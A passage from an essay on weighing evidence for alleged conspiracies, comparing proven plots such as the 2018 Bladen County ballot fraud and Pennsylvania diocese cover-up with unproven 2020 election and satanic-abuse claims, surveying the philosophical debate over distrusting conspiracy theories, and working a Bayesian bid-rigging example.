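The companies can argue that supporting a proposal is not a promise to carry it out. The timing proves little, because a prominent essay about a shared concern would attract quick replies even without an agreement. Altman welcomed federal safety rules, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or slow down individually. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety talks. That could mean he thought the cooperation had not yet begun, or that he knew it was legally risky.

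The distributors in Texas changed their contracts after receiving the letter. Comparable evidence here would be that a company delayed work because it expected the others to do the same.

### What carries over to ordinary reasoning

Several of these rules are good advice for anyone. The Supreme Court's demand for stronger evidence when a plot makes no economic sense follows from Bayes' rule, as does Souter's search for an obvious alternative explanation. Evidence for one agreement shouldn't count as proof of a different one, and an incriminating word needs to be read with the messages around it.

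Other parts of the method exist because courts can punish people and impose costs on them. Souter's rule protects defendants from expensive searches for evidence, but a curious newspaper reader doesn't create that expense. The line between tacit collusion and agreement decides who is liable, though a buyer may pay the same price either way. The European test protects firms from fines when an innocent explanation is plausible, even if it is less likely than a cartel.

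A judge who finds that the evidence fits a secret agreement and independent decisions equally well has to rule for the defendants. If the judge is right about the evidence, it doesn't change the probability that they had an agreement. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the mobile carriers had a secret deal, and who agreed with Posner about the evidence, should still have put the chance at 20% after the carriers won.

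## How do imagined conspiracies differ from proven ones?

Courts judge one accusation at a time. We can also learn which evidence matters by comparing a proven plot with an imagined one about the same subject, since then only the evidence differs. Such pairs exist for both elections and child abuse.

### Absentee ballots in North Carolina

In November 2018 the Republican Mark Harris appeared to have won North Carolina's Ninth Congressional District by 905 votes out of about 283,000. But the absentee ballots, which voters request beforehand and return by post, looked strange in two rural counties. Harris won 38% of absentee ballots across the district but 61% in Bladen County. Elsewhere in the district, 10% of people who requested an absentee ballot did not vote, compared with 26% in Bladen and 36% in neighbouring Robeson County, the two highest rates in the state. These numbers come from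 the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Investigation of Election Irregularities Affecting Counties Within the 9th Congressional District* (2019), the order that threw out the result.

The numbers did not prove fraud. A hurricane had hit the area that September, which might have stopped some people from voting. In the Republican primary that May, Harris had won 96% of Bladen's mail votes and 62% of its other votes. Gerry Cohen, an election-law expert, told the radio station WFAE that the county had an organised vote-by-mail operation and that there was "nothing necessarily wrong with that".

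The board's investigators interviewed 142 voters and 30 other people, and collected more than 100,000 pages of records. They found that Harris had hired Leslie McCrae Dowless, a local political operative, who paid workers in cash to collect ballot requests and then, illegally, the ballots themselves. The workers signed as witnesses to votes they hadn't seen and filled in some of the ballots.

Lisa Britt, one of the workers, testified that she forged her mother's signature after Dowless warned her that her own was on too many envelopes. The workers also matched the colour of each voter's ink and posted the ballots in small batches. A voter, Kimberly Robinson, testified that she had given a blank ballot to Britt and another worker. Shortly before the hearing, Dowless gave Britt a note telling her what to say, and Britt sent a photograph of it to an investigator.

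The board voted unanimously for a new election, and by then Harris himself agreed that one was necessary. Dowless died before his criminal trial. All the other workers pleaded guilty, according to Channel 9.

The board did not establish that the fraud had changed the result, and it didn't have to. At the usual rate of 10%, about 360 of the people who requested ballots in the two counties would not have voted. The actual number was 1,169, roughly 800 more than expected. That excess is smaller than the 905-vote margin, and some of those people would have voted for Harris. The ballots that workers filled in may have closed the gap, but nobody knows how many there were.

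Some people had suspected Dowless for years. In the 2016 Republican primary, one of Harris's opponents won 221 of Bladen's 226 mail votes with Dowless's help. Harris's son John studied the public voting data and saw that ballots had arrived in batches. In April 2017 he told his father he was "fairly certain" that Dowless's workers were collecting ballots and mailing them together. Harris hired Dowless about two weeks later.

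### Statistical claims about the 2020 election

Since losing the 2020 presidential election to Joe Biden, Donald Trump has claimed that he lost because of fraud. His supporters offered many statistical arguments for this. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, tested the most prominent ones and concluded that each relied either on a false claim or on a fact that was not unusual.

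The claim about "bellwether" counties was based on a fact. Nineteen counties had voted for the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016, and Biden won only one of them. Trump's supporters found it hard to believe that a candidate could lose the other 18 and still win the presidency.

But Trump had won all 19 in 2016, many of them easily, and only 63 counties nationwide switched from him to Biden. Given how each county voted in 2016, Eggers and colleagues calculated that Biden should have won between one and two of the 19. They also found that a long record of backing winners does little to predict a county's next vote. Some of these records are partly luck. If 3,111 counties had each tossed a coin in all ten elections, about three (3,111 / 2¹⁰) would have picked every winner.

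The claim about voting machines relied on an advantage for Biden that did not exist. Trump's lawyers said that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes to Biden. According to an anonymous analysis, he had received 5.6% more votes than he should have in counties that used machines made by Dominion or another company, Hart. Eggers and colleagues compared Biden's results in 3,111 counties. His share of the vote was 0.7 percentage points higher in counties with Dominion machines, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Once they allowed for how each county had voted in 2016 and compared counties within the same state, his share was 0.6 points lower in counties with Dominion machines.

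Machines that switched votes would also leave a trace, because the paper ballots would no longer match the totals. Georgia used Dominion machines throughout the state and counted its paper ballots by hand after the election. Its recounts confirmed that Trump had lost there by nearly 12,000 votes. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of post-election audits in 856 jurisdictions. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, with no sign of bias towards either candidate.

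These audits test whether officials counted the ballots correctly, not whether the right people filled them in. An audit of Bladen County in 2018 would probably have found nothing wrong, because a machine counts a forged ballot as accurately as an honest one. To show that a scheme like Dowless's took place in 2020, accusers would need similar evidence, such as voters whose ballots had disappeared or workers who admitted taking them. Grimmer and Ramaswamy later assessed Trump's claims, including those about illegal voting. They conclude in their abstract, which Olson quotes, that none of the claims they evaluated provides evidence of fraud.

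The government is still looking for evidence that the 2020 election was rigged. In January 2026 FBI agents took more than 650 boxes of ballots and other records from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. By September the raid had led to no arrests, indictments or new information about the election, according to Groves's *What the raid on Fulton's election warehouse did (and did not) accomplish* (2026). On 20 November investigators interviewed the official who had overseen the county's count, according to Political Wire's *FBI Is Still Looking for Evidence That 2020 Was Rigged* (2026). Four days later a judge ordered the county to give the state election board a copy of the seized records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026).

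An open investigation is not evidence of fraud, particularly when the president who sets the government's priorities is the losing candidate. His administration has every reason to announce any fraud it finds, so its silence counts against the claim, just as the Soviet Union's silence counted against a faked Moon landing. While the investigation continues, though, that silence is only weak evidence.

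### Diocesan files and satanic cults

In August 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury reported credible allegations of child abuse against 301 Catholic priests in six dioceses, with more than 1,000 identifiable victims over 70 years (PBS, *How Catholic churches in Pennsylvania hid decades of abuse*). Church leaders had discouraged victims from reporting the abuse and talked police officers out of investigating, according to *Catholic Church Covered Up Child Sex Abuse in Pennsylvania for Decades* (Goodstein, 2018).

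The jurors heard from dozens of victims. They also subpoenaed more than 500,000 pages of the church's own records, including complaints locked in the "secret archives" that church law requires dioceses to keep (JURIST, *Pennsylvania grand jury report finds Catholic Church covered up more than 1,000*, 2018). These files are strong evidence because church officials had no reason to invent accusations against their own priests and then hide them.

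A grand jury does not hear a full defence, so its broadest statements deserve more caution than the files. In 2019 the Catholic journalist Peter Steinfels argued in the magazine *Commonweal* that the jurors were wrong to say that church leaders did nothing, because some dioceses had changed how they handled complaints. He did not dispute that the abuse was widespread.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many people in the United States and Britain believed that secret satanic cults were abusing and murdering children. Researchers and officials looked for evidence of this:

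- **Kenneth Lanning**, an FBI specialist in crimes against children, published a guide for investigators in 1992. He had at first tended to believe the stories, but no investigation had found the bodies. He pointed out that it is even harder to remove every trace of a bloody killing than to dispose of a body.
- **Jean La Fontaine**, an anthropologist, reviewed 84 alleged cases for the British government in 1994. She found three in which abusers had used rituals, mainly to frighten children and keep them quiet, and none that involved satanism.
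- **Gail Goodman and colleagues** surveyed thousands of American therapists, police departments and other agencies, which reported more than 12,000 accusations. Their 1994 study found no clear evidence of an organised satanic cult, though some individuals had used satanic trappings when abusing children.

These reviews do not show that the children were never abused. They show that nobody could confirm the cults.

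The accusations named suspects and had many witnesses. In 1984, California prosecutors charged seven people connected with the McMartin preschool after interviewers had questioned hundreds of children. Some children described secret tunnels and the killing of animals. The case ended in 1990 without a conviction.

The psychologist Sena Garven and colleagues later tested some of the interviewers' techniques on young children who had met a harmless visitor. The children agreed with 58% of the false accusations about the visitor when interviewers told them what others had supposedly said and praised them for the expected answers, compared with 17% when interviewers only asked leading questions. Hundreds of similar statements are much weaker evidence if the same interviewers helped produce them. The Pennsylvania files do not have this weakness, because officials wrote them years before the grand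 jury existed.

### A forged record

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery that resembles the kind of record that proves a real plot. It is presented as a set of speeches by Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. A Russian newspaper published it in 1903, and it spread through Europe and America after the First World War.

In August 1921 Philip Graves, a correspondent for *The Times* of London, showed that *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* took much of its text from *The Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, an 1864 French satire by Maurice Joly. Joly's book attacked Emperor Napoleon III and had nothing to do with Jews. Graves printed passages from the two works side by side. The historian Norman Cohn later counted more than 160 borrowed passages, about two-fifths of the *Protocols*.

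If the speeches were real, the speakers would have had to recite a little-known French satire, often in its original order, while plotting in secret. A forger copying from the book would easily explain the overlap. The likelihood ratio of authenticity to forgery is so close to zero that no reasonable prior odds could make the document likely to be genuine.

Six months before Graves's articles, the carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper had promoted the *Protocols*, defended them by saying that "they fit in with what is going on". That fit is no evidence that they were genuine. A forger who wants people to believe a document will make it match their fears, so a forgery is at least as likely to fit as a genuine document.

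In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler claimed that a newspaper's complaints that the *Protocols* were forged were the best proof that they were real. He would presumably have taken silence as an admission too. A response can't be evidence for a claim if any other response would also have counted in its favour.

Before relying on a document, we should ask who had it before it became public and whether anything outside the document confirms it. The *Protocols* had no credible history, and nobody ever found the meetings, the speakers or any other papers from the supposed plot. The minutes that placed an NSA cryptologist at a Crypto AG meeting were much better supported, because an engineer from another company remembered her.

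### Odd details found afterwards

Many conspiracy theories start from strange details that people noticed only after the event. Suppose investigators look at 500 details of an ordinary event, such as the weather, the witnesses' jobs and the times of phone calls, and each detail has a 1 in 100 chance of looking odd by coincidence. About five will look odd. If the details are independent, the chance that at least one will is

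1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Even if a real plot guaranteed an odd detail, the likelihood ratio for finding at least one would be only 1 / 0.993, or about 1.007, so finding one is almost no evidence of a plot. The number of odd details could be stronger evidence, since ten or more would turn up by chance only about 3% of the time. But we can use that figure only if somebody has also counted the details that looked normal, and people who collect anomalies rarely do. Odd details also come in groups, since one unusual fact, such as a storm, can make many others look strange.

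An odd detail can also have an innocent explanation that nobody would guess. When President Kennedy was shot in Dallas in 1963, a man near his car was holding an open umbrella on a sunny day, and some people thought he was signalling to the gunmen. In 1978 Louie Steven Witt told a congressional committee that he was the man. He said he had been using the umbrella to heckle Kennedy. It was a reference to the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, whose policy of appeasing Hitler Kennedy's father had supported.

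A badly chosen test can make an ordinary event look like an anomaly. In a lawsuit over the 2020 election, Texas cited an expert report by Charles Cicchetti as showing that Biden had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning legitimately. Cicchetti had tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate in 2016, had the same expected number of votes in particular states. They obviously didn't. In Arizona, for example, Biden won 49.4% of 3.33 million votes and Clinton won 44.6% of 2.41 million. The tiny probability was evidence that voting had changed since 2016, not that Biden had won unfairly.

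Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to state results going back to 1960, and it flagged a supposedly impossible change in 1,488 of 1,498 cases. A test that flags nearly every election has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which makes it far worse than the price screens that flag one honest market in ten.

Analysts can also try many methods and report only the one that gives a striking result. In a paper that Trump shared, the economist John Lott compared voting in neighbouring precincts and concluded that absentee counting in Fulton County had hurt Trump. Eggers and colleagues found that listing the counties in a different, equally reasonable order reversed this conclusion.

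The Bladen figures were anomalies too, and some analysts studied them only after the 2018 election, but they were better evidence because people had suspected that county in advance. In a draft abstract on Election Law Blog, the political scientist Michael Herron compared mail votes with election-day votes across North Carolina's 100 counties in five elections. Of up to 500 combinations of county and year, the strangest was Bladen in 2018. One combination had to be the strangest, but if it had been random, the probability that it would be one already under suspicion would have been about 1 in 500.

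The best way to investigate an anomaly is to make a prediction from it and check it against new data. John Harris's suspicions in 2017 implied that Dowless's workers would collect ballots again if hired, and investigators could test that by asking voters which people had come to their doors.

### Which differences matter?

| | Ninth District | 2020 fraud claims | Pennsylvania dioceses | Satanic cults |
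|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One operative and his workers, mainly in two counties | Officials or machines in several states | Six dioceses over 70 years | Secret networks in at least two countries |
| Records | Payments, emails and a note to a witness | No records of a plot | The dioceses' own files | No records of a cult |
| Named participants | Yes, and several admitted their part | People accused, but no plot proved | Yes, in the dioceses' files | People accused, but no cult proved |
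| Independent confirmation | Voters, workers and voting data | Recounts and audits contradicted the main claims | Victims and church files | Reviews found none |
| Response to failed predictions | Investigators found what critics had predicted | Many believers switched to other claims | Subpoenas produced the files | Some believers said the cults had destroyed the evidence |

Readers of this table already know which claims proved true, so the differences look clearer than they were at the time. Two pairs are also too few to show how reliable each sign is.

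**Scope.** A plot with fewer participants is easier to keep secret, but the real Pennsylvania concealment involved hundreds of priests and lasted 70 years. Each diocese dealt with its own cases and many victims were afraid to speak, so the concealment didn't depend on one group keeping one secret. Large scope is a useful warning sign mainly when everyone involved would have to understand and protect the same secret, as in the Moon-landing calculation.

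Real plots often leave paperwork, but some leave little. Dowless paid his workers in cash, and the consulting firm that paid him didn't ask for receipts for his expenses. If Britt and the others had kept quiet, investigators would have had only the voting data, the payments to Dowless and some suspicious emails, which might not have been enough. An impressive record can also be fake, as the *Protocols* were.

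An accusation that names a particular person is easier to check, because investigators can look at that person's payments, messages and movements. But a name doesn't by itself make the accusation more likely to be true. Prosecutors charged seven people in the McMartin case and convicted none of them.

**Independent confirmation** is the strongest sign of a real conspiracy, provided the sources really are independent. Robinson, the voter, testified that she had handed over a blank ballot, and Britt, the worker, admitted that Dowless's team had collected such ballots. The payments and voting data did not depend on either woman's memory. In the satanic cases, by contrast, many accounts agreed because the same ideas and interview methods had spread among the people collecting the accounts. Confirmation can take decades, though, as it did for Crypto AG.

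A claim should become less believable when something it predicts doesn't happen. If machines switched votes in Georgia, a hand count of the paper ballots should have exposed it. Someone who still believes the claim after the hand count found no such switching has to assume a second secret, such as officials also swapping the paper ballots. That would explain the result, but it requires more conspirators and was less likely to begin with.

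The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky describes people who abandon particular claims when those claims fail but still believe that "something must be wrong". Others refuse to believe that anything happens by accident. Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, drove away in a car without a licence plate, and some people took this carelessness as proof that federal agents had framed him. Lewandowsky also describes reasoning that treats evidence against a plot as evidence for it. When inquiries cleared climate scientists of wrongdoing, for example, some people concluded that the inquiries were rigged.

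Lewandowsky suggests that we can use such habits to judge whether a theory is likely to be true. He notes that conventional investigation exposed real plots such as Iran-Contra, and argues that we should dismiss a theory if all the evidence for it comes from this kind of reasoning. That seems right but incomplete. People accept a plot as real only after someone produces conventional evidence, so all the accepted ones will have it. Some people also believe true things for bad reasons. Anyone who decided in 2017 that Dowless was a crook because he looked shifty would have been reasoning badly, even though the voting data was odd.

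## Should conspiracy theories be distrusted from the start?

Some philosophers, called generalists, think conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before we look at any particular one. Particularists think we have to judge each theory on its own evidence. Lewandowsky would dismiss a theory only after looking at how its supporters argue. The dispute matters in practice because nobody has time to investigate every claim they hear, so a first reaction is often the only one.

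### Popper's target

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who wanted it to happen and secretly planned it. Popper thought this view was a leftover from religion, with powerful men in the place of Homer's scheming gods. He accepted that conspiracies occur but thought few of them ultimately succeed, because actions have consequences that nobody intended. For example, someone who wants to buy a house does not want house prices to rise, but adds to demand and pushes them up slightly.

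Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees with Popper that the "conspiracy theory of society" is false but replies that almost nobody holds it. Politicians who see plots everywhere try to defeat them, which would make no sense if they thought plots always worked.

Pigden also doubts the claim that plots rarely succeed. Every coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688 English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and several of King James II's officers deserted him by prior arrangement. Failed plots can also have large effects, as the 1991 coup attempt did by hastening the end of the Soviet Union. A plot can also achieve much of its aim before it collapses, as the lysine cartel did.

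Popper's argument is therefore a good warning against assuming that somebody planned every outcome, but it is little help in judging any particular accusation. Pigden illustrates this with George II, who became king of Great Britain in 1727 and delayed naming his chief minister. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a much larger income. Queen Caroline may have planned the delay, or noticed its advantages once it had begun, or had nothing to do with it. Popper's argument gives us no reason to prefer any of these explanations, so we would need evidence such as letters between the king and queen.

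Pigden worries that officials use the general argument to avoid particular questions. In a 1986 trial over the spy memoir *Spycatcher*, a lawyer suggested that the British government had let a friendly journalist reveal an embarrassing affair. The head of the civil service answered, "It is a very ingenious conspiracy theory and it is quite untrue." Pigden thinks the lawyer was probably right.

### What happens when a plot has to grow

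Keeley tried to find out what is wrong with the conspiracy theories we should reject. A theory that explains the odd details as well as everything else looks better than the official account. But some of those details will be wrong, because witnesses misremember and early news reports contain mistakes. So even a true account should not fit every detail, and a theory that does has probably explained some errors as if they were facts.

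He does not object that such theories are impossible to disprove. That would be a serious fault in physics, where particles do not try to mislead the physicist, but people under investigation sometimes do, as President Nixon did during Watergate. Investigators who dropped their theory as soon as the evidence pointed the other way might never have exposed him.

Keeley objects to how much distrust a conspiracy theory needs to survive. Each investigator whom believers add to the plot, such as the FBI in the Oklahoma City case, is another source they must also distrust on other subjects. Most of us have never checked that gold is an element or that a platypus is a mammal. We rely on institutions for nearly everything we know, so a theory that requires all of them to lie leaves us little reason to believe anything else.

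Adding plotters makes a theory less likely, by an amount that depends on how many there are and how independently they act. Suppose a theory needs three separate bodies to help with a cover-up, and each has a 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that all three help is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If all three answer to the same minister, it could be close to 10%.

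Sometimes a conspiracy does involve more people than first suspected. In 1994, when the Swiss police found little evidence against Crypto AG, a critic might have replied that Swiss intelligence was hiding something. The critic would have been right, although the reply would have sounded like an excuse, and it required only two or three more people to keep quiet. Keeley's argument is much stronger against theories that need thousands of independent people to lie.

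### The case for judging each theory separately

Keeley himself found no general test for separating good conspiracy theories from bad ones. He listed five features of the bad ones, such as sinister aims and a conflict with the official story, but noted that Watergate had all five.

He also listed theories for readers to consider. One was that aliens mutilate cattle while the government keeps quiet, and another was that the NSA monitors and records all transatlantic communications. Both alleged a secret government plot. The second was probably an exaggeration, but Snowden's exposure of PRISM later showed that it was much nearer the truth than the first.

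Particularists make a similar argument from history. Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, asks which explanations conspiracy theories are supposed to be less likely than. Often the rival explanation is a conspiracy too, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which al-Qaeda planned in secret. Dentith also lists real scandals that people had dismissed as conspiracy theories, including Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, and thinks we underestimate how often people conspire. Hagen adds that a conspiracy theory need not involve a vast plot or unusually clever plotters.

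David Coady argues that people who are too unwilling to believe in conspiracies help conspirators escape detection. Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, calls a policy of never believing conspiracy theories the intellectual equivalent of "self-mutilation", since anyone who followed it would have to reject much of recorded history.

These arguments refute the case for dismissing every conspiracy theory from the start, but they don't show that a typical accusation is likely to be true, because how often people conspire is a separate question from how often accusations of conspiracy are right.

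### How easily can we invent a plot?

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, gives a recipe for turning any event into a conspiracy theory:

1. Treat the official account as a cover story. If it already involves a plot, say that someone staged that plot.
2. Look for gaps and contradictions in it. Every account has some.
3. Find somebody who benefited, and accuse them.
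4. Explain missing evidence by saying that the plotters destroyed it, and contrary evidence by saying that they planted it.
5. Accuse critics of being in on the plot, or of having fallen for it.

The recipe works even on Watergate, which some people believe Nixon's enemies staged to remove him.

Boudry argues that the recipe for conspiracy theories works whether or not there was a plot, so the existence of a popular theory is almost no evidence that it is true. By the same reasoning, it is almost no evidence against the theory either, so the case for distrust has to rest on the low chance that a secret plot lay behind the event in the first place.

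Boudry also thinks we should be suspicious when an event attracts several incompatible theories. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans believed that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing Kennedy. When asked who else was involved, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA and 5% Cuba. At most one complete account can be right, which limits the probability of each, but some of these suspects could have worked together. People also disagree about real plots before there is proof, as they did about who was behind Crypto AG.

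In *Some problems with particularism*, the philosopher Keith Harris (2022) argues that we should expect a new conspiracy theory to be false before we know its details, because most past ones have been false. He uses the term only for theories that contradict the consensus of the relevant experts. Examples include theories that linked Hillary Clinton to the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, and claims that Joe Biden was a hologram, a clone or an actor.

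This is probably right about conspiracy theories as a whole, but we must count the ones that experts once rejected and later accepted, or the record will look worse than it is. Judging theories as a class also gives the hologram theory the same weight as a detailed allegation with named witnesses. Harris replies that we can tell these apart only by looking more closely. But we usually learn what a theory claims when we learn that it is a conspiracy theory, so we can compare it with similar claims from the start.

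### Theories that absorb the evidence against them

Giulia Napolitano has suggested that a conspiracy theory is a way of believing in a plot, in which the believer dismisses all contrary evidence as the plotters' work. It is reasonable to expect real plotters to plant some false evidence, but not to assume that all contrary evidence is false.

On Napolitano's account, two people can make the same accusation and only one of them has a conspiracy theory. John Harris's suspicion that Dowless was collecting ballots would count as a conspiracy theory only if no evidence, including the voting data, could have changed his mind. The account explains well what is wrong with some believers, but it is less useful for judging the accusation, since Dowless was guilty whether or not Harris was open to evidence.

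In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) thinks that "insulated" is the wrong word, because believers do respond to contrary evidence by adding to the theory, as scientists often do. But good scientists then work out what the revised theory predicts and look for it. If officials destroyed the evidence of a plot, for example, somebody gave the order, and there may be gaps in the files or clerks who remember it. A believer who adds a cover-up to the theory and never looks for signs of it is only protecting the theory. The philosopher Steve Clarke contrasts the Watergate reporters, whose theory led them to new facts, with people who think Elvis Presley faked his death, whose theory has led to none.

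This treatment of evidence is one of four warning signs that Noordhof identifies. The others are:

- **Conflict with a well-supported official account.** It has to rest on relevant expertise, and an official statement alone is not enough.
- **Conflict with most independent experts.** If one expert believes something only because another does, they count as one.
- **Too much freedom in explaining behaviour.** We can nearly always find a motive that fits what someone did. If an official denies a plot, he is lying, and if he resigns, he feels guilty.

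Noordhof argues that it is wrong to believe a theory with any of these signs unless there is enough evidence to overcome them. Someone who doesn't believe the theory need not think it is false, and can still give it some chance of being true. He calls his view sub-category generalism because it applies to theories with certain features, not to every theory about a plot.

### Deferring to experts, and to the accused

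Two of Noordhof's signs depend on trusting other people's judgement. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued for this kind of trust since 2007, when he wrote that a conspiracy theory is unwarranted at first sight if it conflicts with an official account. Thorpe and Kallestrup define a conspiracy theory as one undermined by the testimony of people in a better position to know, and if their definition is right, generalism follows.

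Experts can be worth listening to even if they aren't very reliable. Harris points out that nutrition scientists often contradict one another, so we may hesitate to believe what they recommend. But if they reject a miracle diet, that is still a good reason to doubt it, provided nobody else knows more about the subject.

Deference works badly when the people we would defer to are the accused, because the best-informed people may also have the strongest reasons to lie. Boudry accepts that we can't refute the claim that the US government staged the attacks of 2001 just by citing the US government. A citizen who trusted Swiss intelligence about Crypto AG in 1994 would have believed something false.

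A conspiracy theory can be checked against the views of informed people who are not among the accused and don't depend on them. Structural engineers around the world can study how the Twin Towers fell, and Soviet astronomers had no reason to protect NASA if it had faked the Moon landings. Outsiders had much less evidence to examine about Crypto AG's secret, so few independent experts had opinions worth much. Noordhof also accepts that conflict with an official account is no longer a reason to doubt a theory where the government controls who counts as an expert.

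Some conspiracy theories come from people in power. Donald Trump, for example, was still president when he began making his claims about the 2020 election. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) criticises generalists for concentrating on outsiders and neglecting theories that dominant institutions put forward. We should therefore defer to people because of what they know rather than the office they hold.

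Sometimes there is no careful official account. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* presents three such cases, in which rejecting the official version is not a sign of irrationality. The driver who suspects the petrol stations is in a similar position, since no expert has looked at her town's prices.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

If "conspiracy theory" means any explanation that involves a secret plot, then generalism is obviously false, and hardly any philosopher has held it. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) therefore want to drop the labels "generalism" and "particularism", which they think mix up the debate about what the term means with the debate about what, if anything, is wrong with the theories. The table applies four definitions of the term to the driver's suspicion, which nobody has investigated.

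| What "conspiracy theory" means | Who favours it | Does the driver have one? | Is it suspect from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any explanation by a secret plot | Pigden, Dentith | Yes | No |
| An alleged plot that contradicts the consensus of relevant experts | Harris | No, since there is no consensus | Yes, because most have been false |
| A belief in a plot that no evidence could change | Napolitano | Only if nothing would change her mind | Yes, as a way of believing |
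| A theory that survives only by giving the plotters extraordinary powers | Boudry | No | Yes |

Only the neutral definition clearly includes her suspicion, and under that definition nobody thinks the suspicion deserves special distrust. The generalists' arguments mostly concern theories that have already failed some test, such as an inquiry or an expert review.

Settling the definitions does not end the disagreement. Harris accepts a weak particularism, which holds that the evidence should decide each case, but rejects a strong version, which adds that there is no general evidence against conspiracy theories. Dentith and Pigden (2026) reply that generalists face a dilemma, because "true versions are not telling, and telling versions are not true". If generalism calls only for mild initial doubt, it cannot justify dismissing a theory without examining it.

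That is right about dismissal, but mild doubt still matters. Most people will never examine the evidence for most of the theories they hear, so they will usually keep their initial level of belief. Someone who starts out thinking a theory is 2% likely to be true will treat the accused very differently from someone who starts at 30%.

### A claim that nobody has examined

Both sides can accept that calling a new claim a conspiracy theory doesn't count against it, that a few unexplained details don't prove it, and that nobody should believe it yet, though it may be worth investigating. In the invented example, the driver's suspicion had a 7% chance of being right after a matching price rise. Suppose that a cartel would cost the town $400,000 a year, and that an official could check invoices and phone records for $5,000. Even if the check missed half of all cartels, its expected benefit in the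 first year would be 0.07 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $14,000, so it is worth making even though the owners are probably innocent.

Generalists and particularists still disagree about how to treat claims with Noordhof's warning signs. Some particularists, including Dentith, accept that such signs exist but use them to decide which theories to investigate first. They think only an investigation can justify rejecting a theory. Noordhof thinks the signs are enough reason not to believe a theory before it is investigated, and would leave most of the checking to journalists and public bodies. His approach seems better for a reader who can't investigate, as long as somebody else does.

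They also disagree about which mistakes are worse. Coady fears that too much doubt protects the guilty, as it did when Mark Harris hired Dowless despite his son's warning. Another philosopher, Patrick Stokes, stresses the harm that false accusations do to innocent people. The McMartin defendants lived for years under accusations that nobody proved.

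## How should the evidence be weighed?

Most claims of hidden coordination never reach a court or an inquiry, so people have to judge them with whatever evidence they have. Eight steps help them do this consistently:

1. State the claim narrowly: who agreed to what, when, and how many people must know.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Take prior odds from a suitable reference class.
4. Give each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio.
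5. Reduce the ratio of any item that shares a cause or a source with another.
6. Count the evidence that should exist but doesn't, including silence.
7. Decide how sure to be before acting, given what each mistake would cost.
8. Write down what would change the verdict.

Suppose a county has three paving firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and all three have bid on each of the 24 road contracts it has put out to sealed bids in three years. Each has won eight, mostly in turn, and the losing bids have almost never come close to the winner's. For the latest contract, bidders had to add up the areas of three roads (3,480, 2,650 and 1,975 square metres). Alder and Birch both wrote 8,015 instead of the correct total, 8,105. A county official suspects that the firms are taking turns to win, which the British government's *Bid rigging advice for public sector procurers* calls bid rotation.

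### The claim and its rivals

"The paving firms are crooked" is too vague to test. The official should claim only that the owner and the chief estimator of each firm agreed beforehand who would win the county's contracts in these three years. Six people would then know about the agreement, and they would probably have been in touch before each deadline. She shouldn't add that the firms bribed someone or rig bids elsewhere, because an addition can only make the claim less probable.

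| Rival explanation | Losing bids never close | Winners rotate | Same wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms take turns being busy, and a busy firm bids high | Explained | Explained | Not explained |
| Each firm is cheapest near its own depot | Explained | Possible | Not explained |
| Each firm holds back after a win, without any contact (tacit collusion) | Explained | Explained | Not explained |
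| The county's form had the wrong total, or two firms used the same consultant | Not explained | Not explained | Explained |

None of these explains all three facts, so an innocent account needs two of them to be true at once.

Leaving out a rival explanation can make the result badly wrong. Tsapos (2024), in *Betting on Conspiracy*, discusses a model by Gabriel Doyle in which people who reason correctly still accept a false conspiracy theory because the true explanation never occurred to them. If the official forgets that the county wrote the form, the shared mistake will look like much stronger evidence of coordination than it is.

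### From 5% to 76%

Suppose 5% of counties like this one have a ring of paving firms, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The official should choose this figure before looking at the bids.

Chassang and colleagues found in Japan that an extreme shortage of losing bids close to the winning bid is hard to reconcile with competition. Suppose this pattern appears in 60% of counties with a bidding ring and 15% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 4.

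**Rotating winners.** On its own, rotation might appear in 60% of counties with a ring and 20% of the others, a ratio of 3. But Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, point out that differences in cost can produce rotation among competing firms. Firms that take turns being busy will produce both the gap and the rotation. If 40% of honest counties with the gap also have rotating winners, and the figure for counties with a ring stays at 60%, the ratio falls to 60 / 40 = 1.5.

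Two bids may contain the same wrong total because a firm preparing a deliberately losing bid worked from the winner's figures and copied a mistake. Suppose this happens in 5% of counties with a bidding ring, and that 0.5% of other counties have a shared mistake for innocent reasons. A shared mistake is then 10 times as likely in a county with a ring as in one without.

Together the three items multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5 × 10 = 60. The odds become 60 to 19, a probability of about 76%. The same calculation for 10,000 counties looks like this:

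| Counties where | With a ring | Without a ring | Share with a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms bid for paving | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| The losing bids also never come close | 300 | 1,425 | 17% |
| The winners also rotate | 180 | 570 | 24% |
| Two bids also share a mistake | 9 | About 3 | 76% |

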